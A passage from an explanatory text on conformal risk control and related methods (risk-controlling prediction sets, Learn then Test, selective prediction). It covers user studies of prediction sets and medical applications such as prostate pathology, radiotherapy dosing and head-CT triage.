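Bates and colleagues, for example, calculate the missed share separately for each polyp in an image and then average these shares. Suppose an image contains a polyp of 900 pixels and another of 100, and the marking misses only the smaller one. The loss is 10% if the developer counts pixels but 50% if the developer averages over polyps. In their test on the same image collections, they kept this loss within its limit, and the marked area was on average about as large as the polyps.

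A hospital can also limit how often a large error occurs, for example by allowing at most a 5% chance of missing more than a fifth of a tumour. The loss is then 1 if the marking misses more than a fifth and 0 otherwise, and conformal risk control works as before. With 99 calibration scans, at most four may have a miss of that size. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this *quantile risk control*. Snell and colleagues had already developed high-probability guarantees for other measures of large losses, including conditional value-at-risk, the average loss among the worst cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether conformal risk control could also handle those measures.

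In diagnosis, the loss can depend on which diagnosis the set leaves out. Bates and colleagues give an example with a loss of 100 for missing a stroke and 0.1 for leaving out "normal". Their method adds diagnoses to the set in order of loss multiplied by probability, highest first. A stroke with a probability of 1% scores 1.0 and "normal" with a probability of 90% scores 0.09, so the method adds stroke first. They prove that if the model's probabilities are correct, this order gives the smallest sets on average for a given risk.

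### Risk-controlling prediction sets

A hospital that calibrates only once may want a stronger guarantee than one that holds on average over possible calibration sets. *Risk-controlling prediction sets*, which Bates and colleagues introduced before conformal risk control, keep the risk at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. With α = δ = 0.1, the hospital has at least a 90% chance of getting a calibration set that keeps its risk at or below 10%.

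The method calculates an upper confidence bound on the risk at each setting λ, a value that the true risk exceeds with probability at most δ. It then chooses the smallest λ for which the bound is below α both there and at every larger, more cautious setting. The risk can't rise as λ grows, so the method needs no correction for checking many settings.

If the loss is 0 or 1, the exact bound comes from the binomial distribution, by the same calculation as the tolerance limits described earlier. With 1,000 calibration cases and α = δ = 0.1, it allows 87 misses, compared with 99 for conformal risk control. For other losses between 0 and 1, the simplest bound is Hoeffding's inequality. It lowers the limit on the average calibration loss by the same amount as Vovk's simple formula for coverage, so with 1,000 cases and the same α and δ, the average must be below 6.6%.

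Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how much the losses vary. If every marking misses between 5% and 15% of the tumour, the calibration average is much more precise than if some markings miss nothing and others miss everything. With 1,000 cases and a standard deviation of 0.1, the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the variance, raises the permitted average from 6.6% to about 8.5%. Bates and colleagues recommend a newer bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which also adapts to the variance and is usually tighter. Bates and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for a 10% limit, a few thousand for 1%, and about 10,000 for 0.1%. With fewer cases the guarantee still holds, but the sets become larger than necessary.

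### Why selective prediction is harder

In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when it is confident and leaves the other cases to a person. A hospital might let its skin-lesion classifier give a single diagnosis when its highest probability is above a threshold, and require that at most 10% of these diagnoses be wrong.

A stricter threshold usually reduces the error rate, but it can also increase it. Suppose the classifier answers for 100 photographs at a threshold of 0.95 and gets 3 wrong, an error rate of 3%. At 0.98 it answers for only 50 but gets the same 3 wrong, because it was very confident about them, so the error rate is 6%. A higher threshold never adds errors, but it raises the error rate if it removes a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones.

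Conformal risk control could limit wrong answers as a share of *all* photographs, because that share never rises as the threshold increases. But the error rate among answered photographs can be much higher, as it was for single-answer prediction sets. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) explains that the error rate among accepted cases is harder to certify because the number of accepted cases is random.

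### Learn then test

*Learn then test* can control this kind of error because it doesn't need the risk to fall steadily as λ grows. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, which the *Annals of Applied Statistics* published in 2025, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests:

1. List the thresholds to test before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each threshold, assume that its risk is above α. Compute a *p-value*, which limits the probability of calibration results at least as good as the observed ones if that assumption is true.
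3. Accept thresholds with small p-values, using a correction for multiple tests that keeps the chance of accepting *any* unsafe threshold at or below δ.
4. Use any accepted threshold. The developer can choose the one that works best on the same calibration data without weakening the guarantee.

Suppose the hospital has 500 calibration photographs, allows a 10% error rate among answered cases, and sets δ = 0.1. For each threshold, the p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if each answer had a 10% chance of being wrong. The hospital tests the thresholds from strictest to most lenient and stops at the first p-value above 0.1.

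| Threshold | Answers | Wrong answers | Error rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 0.008 | Accept |
| 0.90 | 200 | 11 | 5.5% | 0.017 | Accept |
| 0.80 | 300 | 21 | 7.0% | 0.046 | Accept |
| 0.70 | 400 | 36 | 9.0% | 0.28 | Stop |
| 0.60 | 450 | 54 | 12.0% | | Not tested |

The hospital can use a threshold of 0.80 and let the classifier answer for about 60% of photographs. At 0.70 the observed error rate is also below 10%, but 36 errors in 400 would be quite likely even if the true rate were slightly above 10%.

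This procedure, called *fixed sequence testing*, needs no further correction. To accept any unsafe threshold, the hospital must first accept the earliest unsafe one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. The alternative, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With five thresholds, the hospital could accept only those with a p-value of at most 0.02. That would limit it to a threshold of 0.95 or 0.90, and it would have to send many more photographs to a doctor.

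The developer must choose the testing order without using the calibration data, and a bad order can end the procedure before any threshold passes. If the strictest threshold leaves only ten answers, the p-value is at least 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, so a sequence starting there stops even if all ten are correct. With these limits, a threshold must leave at least 22 answers to pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid the problem in a test on ImageNet by excluding thresholds with fewer than 25 answers. A developer could also use separate tuning data to find a sensible starting threshold.

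The gain from a good order varies. In a test on everyday photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues limited the share of listed objects that were not in the photograph, another error that can rise or fall as the threshold changes. With a limit of 50%, the median number of objects listed per photograph was six with fixed sequence testing and five with Bonferroni.

### Limiting several errors at once

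Learn then test can also control several errors together. The developer computes a p-value for each error and uses the largest, so a setting passes only if it passes for every error.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on an object detector with three settings, which control how many objects it reports, how large their outlines are and how many labels each object gets. They wanted the detector to find at least half of the objects, to draw outlines that overlap the true ones by at least 50% on average, and to include the right label for at least 75% of reported objects. There were 6,250 combinations of settings, so the Bonferroni correction required a p-value below 0.000016. The 3,000 calibration images were enough to reach this threshold, and Angelopoulos and colleagues report that all three errors stayed within their limits. Developers of railway and aviation detectors have since used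 related methods.

Another test combined a classifier for ten kinds of image with a detector for unfamiliar images. The system was allowed to reject at most 5% of ordinary images and to miss the true label for at most 1% of the rest. Calibration used 8,000 images and δ = 0.1, which allowed a 10% chance of exceeding either limit. The most efficient testing procedure exceeded a limit in about 10% of trials, so it was not overly cautious. The system also rejected more than 99% of images from a different collection.

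Like marginal coverage, these limits are averages over the population, so a developer still has to check groups separately.

### Choosing a method

The three methods differ mainly in their guarantees and in the losses they can be used with. The minimum sizes below are for a 10% limit on a loss of 0 or 1, with δ = 0.1 where it applies.

| | Conformal risk control | Risk-controlling prediction sets | Learn then test |
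|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Risk at most α, averaged over calibration sets | Risk at most α with probability 1 − δ | Risk at most α with probability 1 − δ |
| Data | Exchangeable | Independent draws from one distribution | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Loss | Must not rise with caution | Must not rise with caution | Can rise and fall |
| Minimum calibration cases | 9 | 22 | 22, or more with a Bonferroni correction |
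| Usual risk | Just below α | Further below α, especially with few cases | Further below α, especially with many settings |

Conformal risk control works well when labelled cases are scarce and an average guarantee is enough, for example if a team recalibrates often. Risk-controlling prediction sets are better for a system that will keep one threshold for a long time, or for a contract that specifies a maximum error. The developer needs Learn then Test if the loss can both rise and fall as the threshold increases, or if there are several settings to choose together.

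If the loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, the choice between the two high-probability methods makes little difference. An upper confidence bound below α corresponds to a p-value below δ, so testing the settings in order, starting with the most cautious, gives essentially the same threshold as a risk-controlling prediction set.

The *Risk Control* guide in MAPIE's documentation recommends deciding first whether the guarantee should concern coverage or a measure tied to the later decision. If a doctor will choose from a list of diagnoses, ordinary coverage is easier to explain and doesn't require choosing a loss.

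### New methods for losses that rise and fall

Conformal risk control can fail badly when the loss doesn't fall steadily from one setting to the next. Suppose a developer has 100 settings, each with a true risk of 20%, followed by one that is completely safe. The losses are 0 or 1 and are independent between settings, and the method chooses the first setting that looks safe. With 50 calibration cases and a 10% limit, each unsafe setting has only a 1.9% chance of looking safe, but the chance that at least one does is about 85%, so the risk is about 17%. With 200 calibration cases, unsafe settings so rarely look safe that the risk falls below 1%.

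Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse this type of example and prove a limit on the damage for independent cases. If the developer chooses among m settings and the last one has a true risk of at most α, the risk of the chosen setting exceeds α by an amount that grows at most like √(ln(m)/n). For losses between 0 and 1, their formula gives these limits on the excess:

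| Calibration cases | 100 settings | 200 settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 100,000 | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

A developer who wants a 10% limit with 1,000 cases and 100 settings can therefore calibrate for 4.4%, provided that the last setting's risk is also below 4.4%. Doubling the number of settings increases the excess only slightly, but halving the excess takes about four times as many cases. Aldirawi and colleagues show that the excess can be of this order, so a better proof can't remove it for this selection rule.

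Another solution is to replace each loss with the largest value it takes at that setting or any more cautious one. The new loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, so the original guarantee applies. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this works well only if the original loss came close to behaving this way. Otherwise the replacement losses are much too high and the method becomes very cautious. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that can improve on this approach and any other valid rule for the same problem. It uses e-values, which measure evidence against a hypothesis much as a betting monitor's capital does.

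Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead measures how much the result changes when the developer leaves out one case. If the change is small, the method is *stable* and its risk can exceed α only slightly. For selective prediction, he assigns a loss of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong answer and α to no answer. The average loss is then at most α exactly when the error rate among answered cases is at most α. This loss doesn't fall steadily as the method withholds more answers, because withholding a wrong answer lowers it but withholding a correct one raises it.

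Suppose the calibration cases are in order of the model's confidence, and let K be the largest number of places the threshold moves when the developer leaves out one case. The error rate among answered cases is then at most

α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E(K)/(n + 1),

where E(K) is the average of K. With 1,000 cases, α = 0.1 and an average of five places, the excess is at most 0.9 percentage points. The threshold should move little if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. The developer has to estimate E(K) by resampling the data, however, so learn then test still seems safer when the guarantee must be exact.

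Other work adds requirements beyond the error rate. A system that almost never answers can have a very low error rate and still be useless, so *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* also certifies how often it accepts a case. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses two stages to control the errors on accepted cases while keeping their prediction sets small. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) addresses losses other than whether an answer is right or wrong. A hospital triage method also builds on the idea of acting only on confident predictions.

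### Changed populations

The weights for covariate shift carry over directly from coverage to other losses. If case i has weight wᵢ and loss Lᵢ(λ), and the new case has weight w, Angelopoulos and colleagues choose the smallest λ for which

(Σ wᵢLᵢ(λ) + wB) / (Σ wᵢ + w) ≤ α.

In the earlier example, older patients had a weight of 1.6 and younger ones 0.4, so missing half of an older patient's tumour would add 0.8 to the weighted sum, compared with 0.2 for a younger patient. The guarantee is exact if the weights are correct, but Angelopoulos and colleagues leave a full study of estimated weights to later work.

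*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to other departures from exchangeability and tests it on losses such as the share of missed labels. Aldirawi and colleagues also use weights to extend their results, which cover losses that both rise and fall, to changed populations.

### Answers from language models

Selective prediction suits language models, which can give a wrong answer as fluently as a correct one. A developer scores the uncertainty of each answer, compares calibration answers with known correct ones, and sets a threshold above which the system declines to answer. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes two earlier methods for limiting the error rate among accepted answers. COIN uses upper confidence bounds and gives a high-probability guarantee, while LEC limits an average, so it can accept more answers. The paper's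 own method is simpler to apply, but its guarantee holds only as the amount of calibration data grows. All three guarantees depend on how the developer decides which calibration answers are correct. In the question-answering test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a correct answer could lose marks for not matching the reference wording, so the 30% limit applied to lost marks, not factual errors.

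## Giving prediction sets to the people who decide

The coverage theorem limits how often a prediction set misses the true answer, but a doctor usually has to act on one diagnosis. A set of three diagnoses helps only if the doctor makes better decisions with it than without it. Three experiments have tested whether prediction sets help people recruited online. None tested doctors, so the results may not carry over to people who know more about the task than the model does.

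### Sets compared with lists of fixed length

The simplest alternative to a conformal set is a list of the model's top three answers. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in a randomized trial with 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks with a top-three list, a conformal set or no help, so there were nine groups of 50. The researchers measured the coverage of the top-three lists and calibrated the conformal sets to the same level. Participants saw this coverage figure but no probabilities.

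| Task | Possible answers | Stated coverage | Average set size | Effect compared with a top-three list | Effect compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 20 | 94% | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Emotions in online comments | 10 | 92% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Types of name in a text | 20 | 98% | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Each effect is the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. All six are statistically significant. In the emotion task, people with sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with lists. Sets had no consistent effect on speed.

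The sets were shorter than the lists on average, and their length varied with the model's uncertainty. The trial can't fully separate the effects of these two differences, but short length seems to matter a lot. People gained most from sets with a single answer. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with slightly longer sets (2.8 labels on average) at the same coverage target, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

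In two of the three tasks, however, the model alone did better than people with any kind of help. Its first choice was right for 67.2% of the emotion comments, eight percentage points more than people using the sets. A hospital with such a model would need another reason to leave the final choice to a person, such as legal responsibility or information that the model lacks.

### Familiar and unfamiliar images

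Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, gave people a harder task, with 1,000 possible labels and a search tool for finding them. They split 600 people equally among four displays: no prediction, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set with a 95% target. They showed the model's softmax probabilities with the top answer and the top ten, but not with the sets.

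Each person labelled 16 images. Four were like those in the calibration set, and the other 12 had heavy blur, snow or frost added. The researchers also sorted the images by how hard they were for the model and by the size of their sets. These are some of the resulting accuracies:

| Images | Average set size | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
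| Corrupted, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Prediction sets did worst on the easy corrupted images, where the model's top answer was always right. They did best on hard images, although the uncertainty ranges overlap for the familiar images in the first row. For hard familiar images with larger sets, averaging about 52 labels, accuracy with sets was only 52.8%.

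People who saw no predictions were right for 23.6% of the images in the third row and 52.2% of those in the fourth. The sets nearly doubled accuracy for the third row and made no difference for the fourth. Showing people the top answer reduced accuracy for both, because it was almost always wrong for these images.

The sets had an advantage on corrupted images because their coverage stayed high, which no theorem guaranteed. They contained the right label for nine in ten of the hard corrupted images, compared with six in ten and two in ten for the top-ten lists. A different change in the images could have made the sets as misleading as the lists.

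### Restricting the choice to the set

A system can also forbid answers outside the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this on 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers about noisy photographs with 16 possible labels. A strict version allowed only the labels in the set, while a lenient version added an "Other" option that opened up the remaining labels. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the model alone 84.8%.

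The strict version gave higher accuracy at every competitive coverage level. The lenient version lets people correct the set's mistakes by choosing an answer outside it, but at 95% coverage this can help in only one case in twenty, and people have to recognize those cases.

In a strict system, where people must choose from the prediction set, the best coverage target may be something other than 95%. Accuracy equals coverage multiplied by how often people choose correctly when the set contains the answer. Lower coverage makes the sets shorter, which can make the correct answer easier to pick. Suppose that when the set contains the answer, people choose it 82% of the time at 99% coverage, 94% at 92% coverage and 98% at 80% coverage. Their overall accuracy is then 81%, 86% and 78%, so the 92% target is the best of the three.

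Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez search for this target by trying different thresholds on real users. They assume that someone who finds the right answer in a set would also find it in any smaller set that still contains it. Each response therefore gives information about many thresholds, which speeds up the search. Nobody can test this assumption directly, because it concerns what the same person would have done with a different set. In the experiment, people did choose correctly more often from smaller sets, except when the images were very easy.

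Restriction can also harm people who would have been right alone. If a doctor would recognize a melanoma but the set leaves it out, a strict system forces a wrong diagnosis. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) uses conformal risk control to keep the frequency of such cases below a chosen limit. Under a similar assumption, this frequency can be estimated from answers that people gave without help. If the sets leave out the correct diagnosis in 10% of cases, and doctors alone would be right in 40% of those, the harm rate is 4%. Data from two studies with people showed that limiting harm reduces accuracy somewhat.

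### Comparing sets with experts' labels

*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the labels in a set are ones that experts would consider. The study used images of cervical cells from women at a hospital in rural Kenya. Four experts each gave one label to each of 438 test images: normal, low-grade abnormality, high-grade abnormality or artefact. The experts often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

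The study applied three nonconformity scores to three neural networks. These are the ranges across the networks for a 95% target, with coverage measured against the experts' majority label:

| | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 89–93% | 94–96% | 97–98% |
| Labels per set | 1.6–1.9 | 2.1–2.3 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Share of labels in the set that an expert chose | 77–82% | 68–73% | 63–69% |
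| Share of the experts' labels that were in the set | 68–72% | 75–77% | 78–79% |
| Sets identical to the experts' labels | 32–34% | 26–29% | 18–27% |

With RAPS, about a third of the labels in a typical set were ones no expert had chosen. The sets also left out more than a fifth of the labels experts chose. Across all the coverage targets tested, only about 33% of sets matched the experts' labels exactly. Hagos and colleagues warn that doctors may take every label in a set seriously because the set usually contains the true one.

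With a 90% coverage target, LAC achieved only 81% to 86%. One possible cause is that high-grade abnormalities made up 3.6% of the calibration images but 8.9% of the test images, which came from separate slides.

The comparison with experts is demanding because conformal prediction guarantees coverage of the true label, but not that the set will match the range of labels a panel gives. Each expert also gave only one label per image, so a label nobody chose may have been an expert's close second choice. The extra labels are still a practical concern because the task has only four classes, and a set of two or three rules out very little. The study didn't test whether the extra labels led to worse decisions.

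### The decision-theory objection

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic problem in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*: a good decision depends on how likely each answer is and how bad each mistake would be, and a prediction set doesn't include either.

The ambiguous photograph from the worked example had a melanoma probability of 0.15, but with the simplest score its prediction set contained only mole and keratosis. Suppose the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that 15% of patients with a melanoma probability of 0.15 have melanoma. If missing a melanoma does 20 times as much harm as a biopsy, sending the patient home does 0.15 × 20 = 3 times as much harm on average as a biopsy, so the doctor should order the biopsy. A doctor who relied on the set would send the patient home, even if the sets had exactly 90% coverage.

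Sets that do include melanoma are also hard to act on. With the same threshold, if a set contains keratosis and melanoma, the probability of melanoma could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Hullman and colleagues show that there is no single best way to use a set to minimize average loss. A doctor might check whether the set contains their own diagnosis, consider only the diagnoses in it, or treat those diagnoses as equally likely, and each method can lead to a different action.

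Calibrated probabilities avoid this problem but are hard to get when there are many classes, because the data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of classes. Both probabilities and sets are also incomplete if the doctor has information that the model wasn't given, for example that the mole has recently doubled in size, but the doctor can at least adjust a probability.

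The image-labelling results fit this argument fairly well. Showing the top answer with its probability worked best on easy images, where the model was reliable, and did harm on hard corrupted ones, where it was not. But the displays also differed in length, so the results aren't a clean test of sets against probabilities.

### Three replies

Developers can design prediction sets to account for how serious different errors are. Hullman and colleagues cite work by Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2024) that does this, for example by considering how many categories of disease a set spans. Someone must specify in advance how serious each error is. If the developer has this information and calibrated probabilities, the system could calculate the best action directly. Such sets therefore make most sense when the probabilities are unreliable or the doctor has information to add.

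Another reply is that prediction sets suit a cautious decision-maker. Kiyani and colleagues (2025), whose result Hullman and colleagues explain, consider someone who knows only the set and its coverage and wants the best protection against a bad outcome. For any α up to 0.5, that person should choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss across the answers in the set. If the set contains keratosis and melanoma, sending the patient home could lead to a loss of 20 units and a biopsy leads to a loss of 1, so the doctor orders the biopsy.

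This rule limits the harm only when the set contains the true diagnosis. A doctor following it would still send home the patient with the ambiguous photograph, because melanoma isn't in the set. A hospital worried about melanoma should therefore calibrate that class separately and set a higher coverage target for it.

The system can also abstain and pass the case to someone else. Hullman and colleagues treat abstention as an action with its own loss. If a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of 0.2, a model with calibrated probabilities should answer only when its highest probability is above 80%. If the probabilities aren't calibrated, learn then test can still find a threshold that limits the error rate among the answered cases.

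### Deciding what to show

A prediction set is most useful when there are many possible answers, the sets are usually short and the user's job is to pick one answer. Labelling photographs is one such task, and making a first list of possible diagnoses might be another. The display should explain that the coverage figure is an average over many cases, because Jessica Hullman found that even medical papers have applied it to single patients. Requiring users to choose from the set can improve accuracy, but the experiment that showed this used ordinary photographs. A doctor who can examine the patient should be able to overrule the set.

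A probability is better than a prediction set when the decision is between a few actions with very different consequences, such as whether to order a biopsy. For a yes-or-no question, a non-empty set can only be "yes", "no" or "both", so it doesn't show the doctor how likely each answer is. The developer should first check on fresh cases that the probabilities are calibrated, especially near the probability at which the decision changes.

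Before release, the hospital should compare the displays on its own staff and measure the consequences of their decisions. Asking which display they prefer isn't enough. In the image-labelling experiment, people were willing to pay almost the same for all three kinds of prediction, between $1.70 and $1.84, even though their accuracy differed greatly by type of image. The hospital's comparison would need about 90 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between sets and lists in the emotion task.

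Cases with very large sets should usually go to a person without the set, because reading through 90 labels takes time and didn't improve accuracy on the hardest images. However, set size doesn't reliably identify unfamiliar cases. When Hagos and colleagues gave their cervical-cell models images of bone marrow, the sets grew for only one of the three networks. The other two could have passed such images on with short, confident-looking sets, so the system needs a separate check for inputs unlike its calibration data.

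## Adoption in medicine

Most medical studies of conformal prediction test it on stored records. These retrospective tests can measure coverage and set size, but no doctor acts on the results. A hospital learns more by running a system on new patients in *silent mode*, where staff don't see its output. To find out whether patients benefit, the hospital has to show staff the output and compare patient outcomes with and without it, preferably in a randomized trial.

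The best-documented system in hospital use is COMPOSER, which warns emergency nurses at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) that a patient may be developing sepsis. After its introduction, fewer sepsis patients died than a statistical model predicted. But COMPOSER uses conformal prediction only to reject unfamiliar data, so this result isn't evidence that prediction sets help patients.

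### Reviews of clinical studies

For *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, Vazquez and Facelli (2022) searched the literature in April 2021 and found 14 papers that applied the method to clinical problems. They left out drug discovery, toxicology and most image analysis, so the count covers only part of medicine. Most of the teams worked without input from practising clinicians and did not compare approaches.

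One group in the review used records of 6,387 patients admitted with severe abdominal pain. A neural network chose among nine possible conditions from 33 symptoms, and the conformal method showed which conditions it could not rule out. The group reported no test of this output in a hospital. Another paper in the count reported tests of its method on five non-clinical data sets and only one clinical one, a collection of heart rhythms.

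Later reviews don't update this count directly. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2025) surveys uncertainty methods in general. The medical-education site Omnicuris (2026) describes a review of more than 100 studies, apparently about medical language models.

Vazquez and Facelli's 2022 review overstates what conformal prediction can do, and so does Omnicuris. The review recommends the method for judging the accuracy of individual predictions, which is close to the misreading that Jessica Hullman later criticized. Omnicuris claims that distribution-free tools provide "crucial robustness against dataset shift". That is wrong, as was shown when the kidney-disease models lost coverage at a second hospital.

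### Prostate biopsies

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, tested the method on microscope images of prostate biopsies. The images came from a screening trial in Stockholm. A neural network first decided whether a biopsy contained cancer and then graded the cancer from 1 to 5. These are the results for new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data:

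| Task and method | Wrong | Correct single answer | Several answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer or benign, network alone | 14 (2%) | 780 (98%) | | |
| Cancer or benign, conformal, 99.9% target | 1 (0.1%) | 618 (78%) | 175 (22%) | 0 |
| Grade, network alone | 117 (33%) | 237 (67%) | | |
| Grade, conformal, 67% target | 98 (28%) | 174 (49%) | 72 (20%) | 10 (3%) |
| Grade, conformal, 80% target | 62 (18%) | 132 (37%) | 153 (43%) | 7 (2%) |

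Conformal prediction reduced the errors in cancer detection from 14 to 1, but it also left 175 biopsies for a pathologist to decide. The comparison doesn't show how many errors the network alone would have made if it had also left its 175 least certain cases to a pathologist. Much of the improvement may come from letting the system abstain, which doesn't require conformal prediction. Conformal prediction adds a principled way to choose when to abstain.

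The standard threshold formula requires at least 999 calibration cases for a 99.9% coverage target, but the study had only 837 biopsies, with several from each man. It therefore seems safer to treat 99.9% as a very strict setting than as guaranteed coverage.

A low target made some grading results worse. The network alone was wrong for 15% of grade 1 cancers, while the conformal version with a 67% target was wrong for 28%, because that target allows a third of the prediction sets to omit the correct grade. Raising the target to 85% for grade 1 alone reduced the error rate for that grade to 12%. Olsson and colleagues appear to have chosen this combination of targets after seeing the first results on the same biopsies, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

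They also compared the sets with the grades that 23 specialist pathologists had each given to 87 biopsies. With an 80% target, the sets contained 83% of these individual grades. Hagos and colleagues describe their cervical-cell study as the first to validate conformal prediction against labels from several experts per image, but this earlier test was similar, though it mainly measured whether the sets included the experts' grades.

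### New scanners and unusual tissue

In the prostate study, Olsson and colleagues tested the effect of changing scanners. They trained the network only on images from one make of scanner, then tested it on 449 slides that they had scanned on both that make and another. Coverage met its target on images from the first make but fell short at every target level on images of the same slides from the second. Since the tissue was identical, only the scanner can explain the difference.

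Coverage also did not match its target on 330 slides from another laboratory and on 1,220 slides from a hospital in Stavanger, Norway. The researchers could detect these differences by comparing the distribution of predictions on a small sample of new slides with that in the calibration set. They needed 49 slides for the new scanner, 10 for the other laboratory and 12 for Stavanger. A hospital could run a similar check before first using a system. If the check finds a difference, the hospital still has to recalibrate or retrain the model on local slides.

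Another test used 179 biopsies with rare forms of cancer or harmless tissue that looks like cancer. The network alone was wrong for 44 (25%). With conformal prediction it made 3 errors, but it flagged 143 biopsies (80%) as unreliable. If the remaining 36 all received a single answer, about 8% of those answers were wrong. The method was therefore useful for directing unusual tissue to a pathologist, but its single answers were still much less reliable than those for ordinary biopsies.

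Olsson and colleagues also estimated how well the system and pathologists would perform together. They assumed that a pathologist would diagnose the flagged biopsies with expert accuracy, so the estimate doesn't include any effect of the prediction sets on the pathologist's judgement.

TRUECAM, a more recent framework for pathology, adds safeguards to existing models that distinguish types of lung cancer. According to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University's own account (PolyU, 2026), the models were more accurate, robust and fair with TRUECAM than without it. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the research. However, PolyU describes the tests as computational experiments, so they are at the same stage as the prostate study.

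### Radiotherapy doses

Before radiotherapy, planners decide how much radiation each part of the body should receive. A model trained on past plans can predict a suitable dose for every *voxel*, a small block of the three-dimensional scan. *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction* (Brodeur, Charest and Archambault, 2026) puts intervals around these doses for patients with head and neck cancer.

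The voxels in a scan can't serve as separate calibration cases, and neither can several images of one patient. Calibrating each voxel position separately would preserve the guarantee, but the same position might be inside one patient's head and outside another's, so the intervals would have little anatomical meaning.

Brodeur and colleagues therefore give each patient a single score. In the strictest version, the score is the largest error anywhere in the scan:

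s(x, y) = max over all voxels v of |yᵥ − f(x)ᵥ|,

where yᵥ is the true dose and f(x)ᵥ the predicted one. The threshold then comes from the usual rank calculation. With a 90% target, at least 90% of patients will have every voxel's true dose inside its interval.

Suppose we take the largest error for each of 99 calibration patients, and the 90th smallest of these errors is 12 gray, the unit of absorbed dose. Every voxel in a new patient then gets an interval of 12 gray either side of the prediction, even if most errors are below 1 gray. Brodeur and colleagues found that such intervals were highly conservative.

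Their less strict version ignores each patient's largest errors. For example, the score could be the 95th percentile of the patient's voxel errors. If this lowers the threshold to 3 gray, the intervals become a quarter as wide, but the guarantee is weaker because it only requires that at least 90% of patients have at least 95% of their voxels covered. The uncovered voxels could all lie in the spinal cord, where an unexpectedly high dose can be dangerous.

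Calibrating each anatomical region separately addresses this problem. Brodeur and colleagues also tried scaling the intervals by the disagreement among several neural networks, so that voxels with more uncertain predictions get wider intervals. Each change narrowed the intervals in some regions. Coverage was consistent with the targets throughout, but they still question whether covering voxels is the right goal for intervals that planners can use.

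The title's claim is narrow, because a 2024 study by Fischer and colleagues, which Brodeur and colleagues cite, had already used risk-controlling prediction sets for dose *calculation*. The earlier method limited the average share of voxels outside their intervals, while the new one limits how often a patient's voxel coverage falls below a chosen level. Neither study shows whether planners make better decisions with the intervals.

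### Conformal triage of head scans

A project at Massachusetts General Hospital used a different kind of guarantee. The developers built their method, *conformal triage*, on an existing model that detects bleeding and other serious abnormalities on computed tomography (CT) scans of the head. The method sorts scans into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups instead of producing prediction sets.

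The guarantee for the high-risk group applies to its *positive predictive value*, the share of scans in the group that are abnormal. The guarantee for the low-risk group applies to its *negative predictive value*, the share that are free of serious abnormalities. These figures are more useful to a radiologist than coverage because they measure how far to trust a scan's classification.

The method uses the Learn then Test procedure to choose a threshold for each group. It accepts a threshold for the high-risk group only if the calibration scans give strong evidence that enough of the selected scans are abnormal.

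The developers calibrated the method on 3,000 of 9,122 scans and tested it on the rest. This calibration set is far larger than the small ones that Kladny and colleagues warn about. With targets of 90% for the positive predictive value and 95% for the negative one, the method left 14% of scans in the uncertain group. It wrongly marked 8 normal scans as abnormal, compared with 233 for a single threshold that classified every scan and gave the same negative predictive value.

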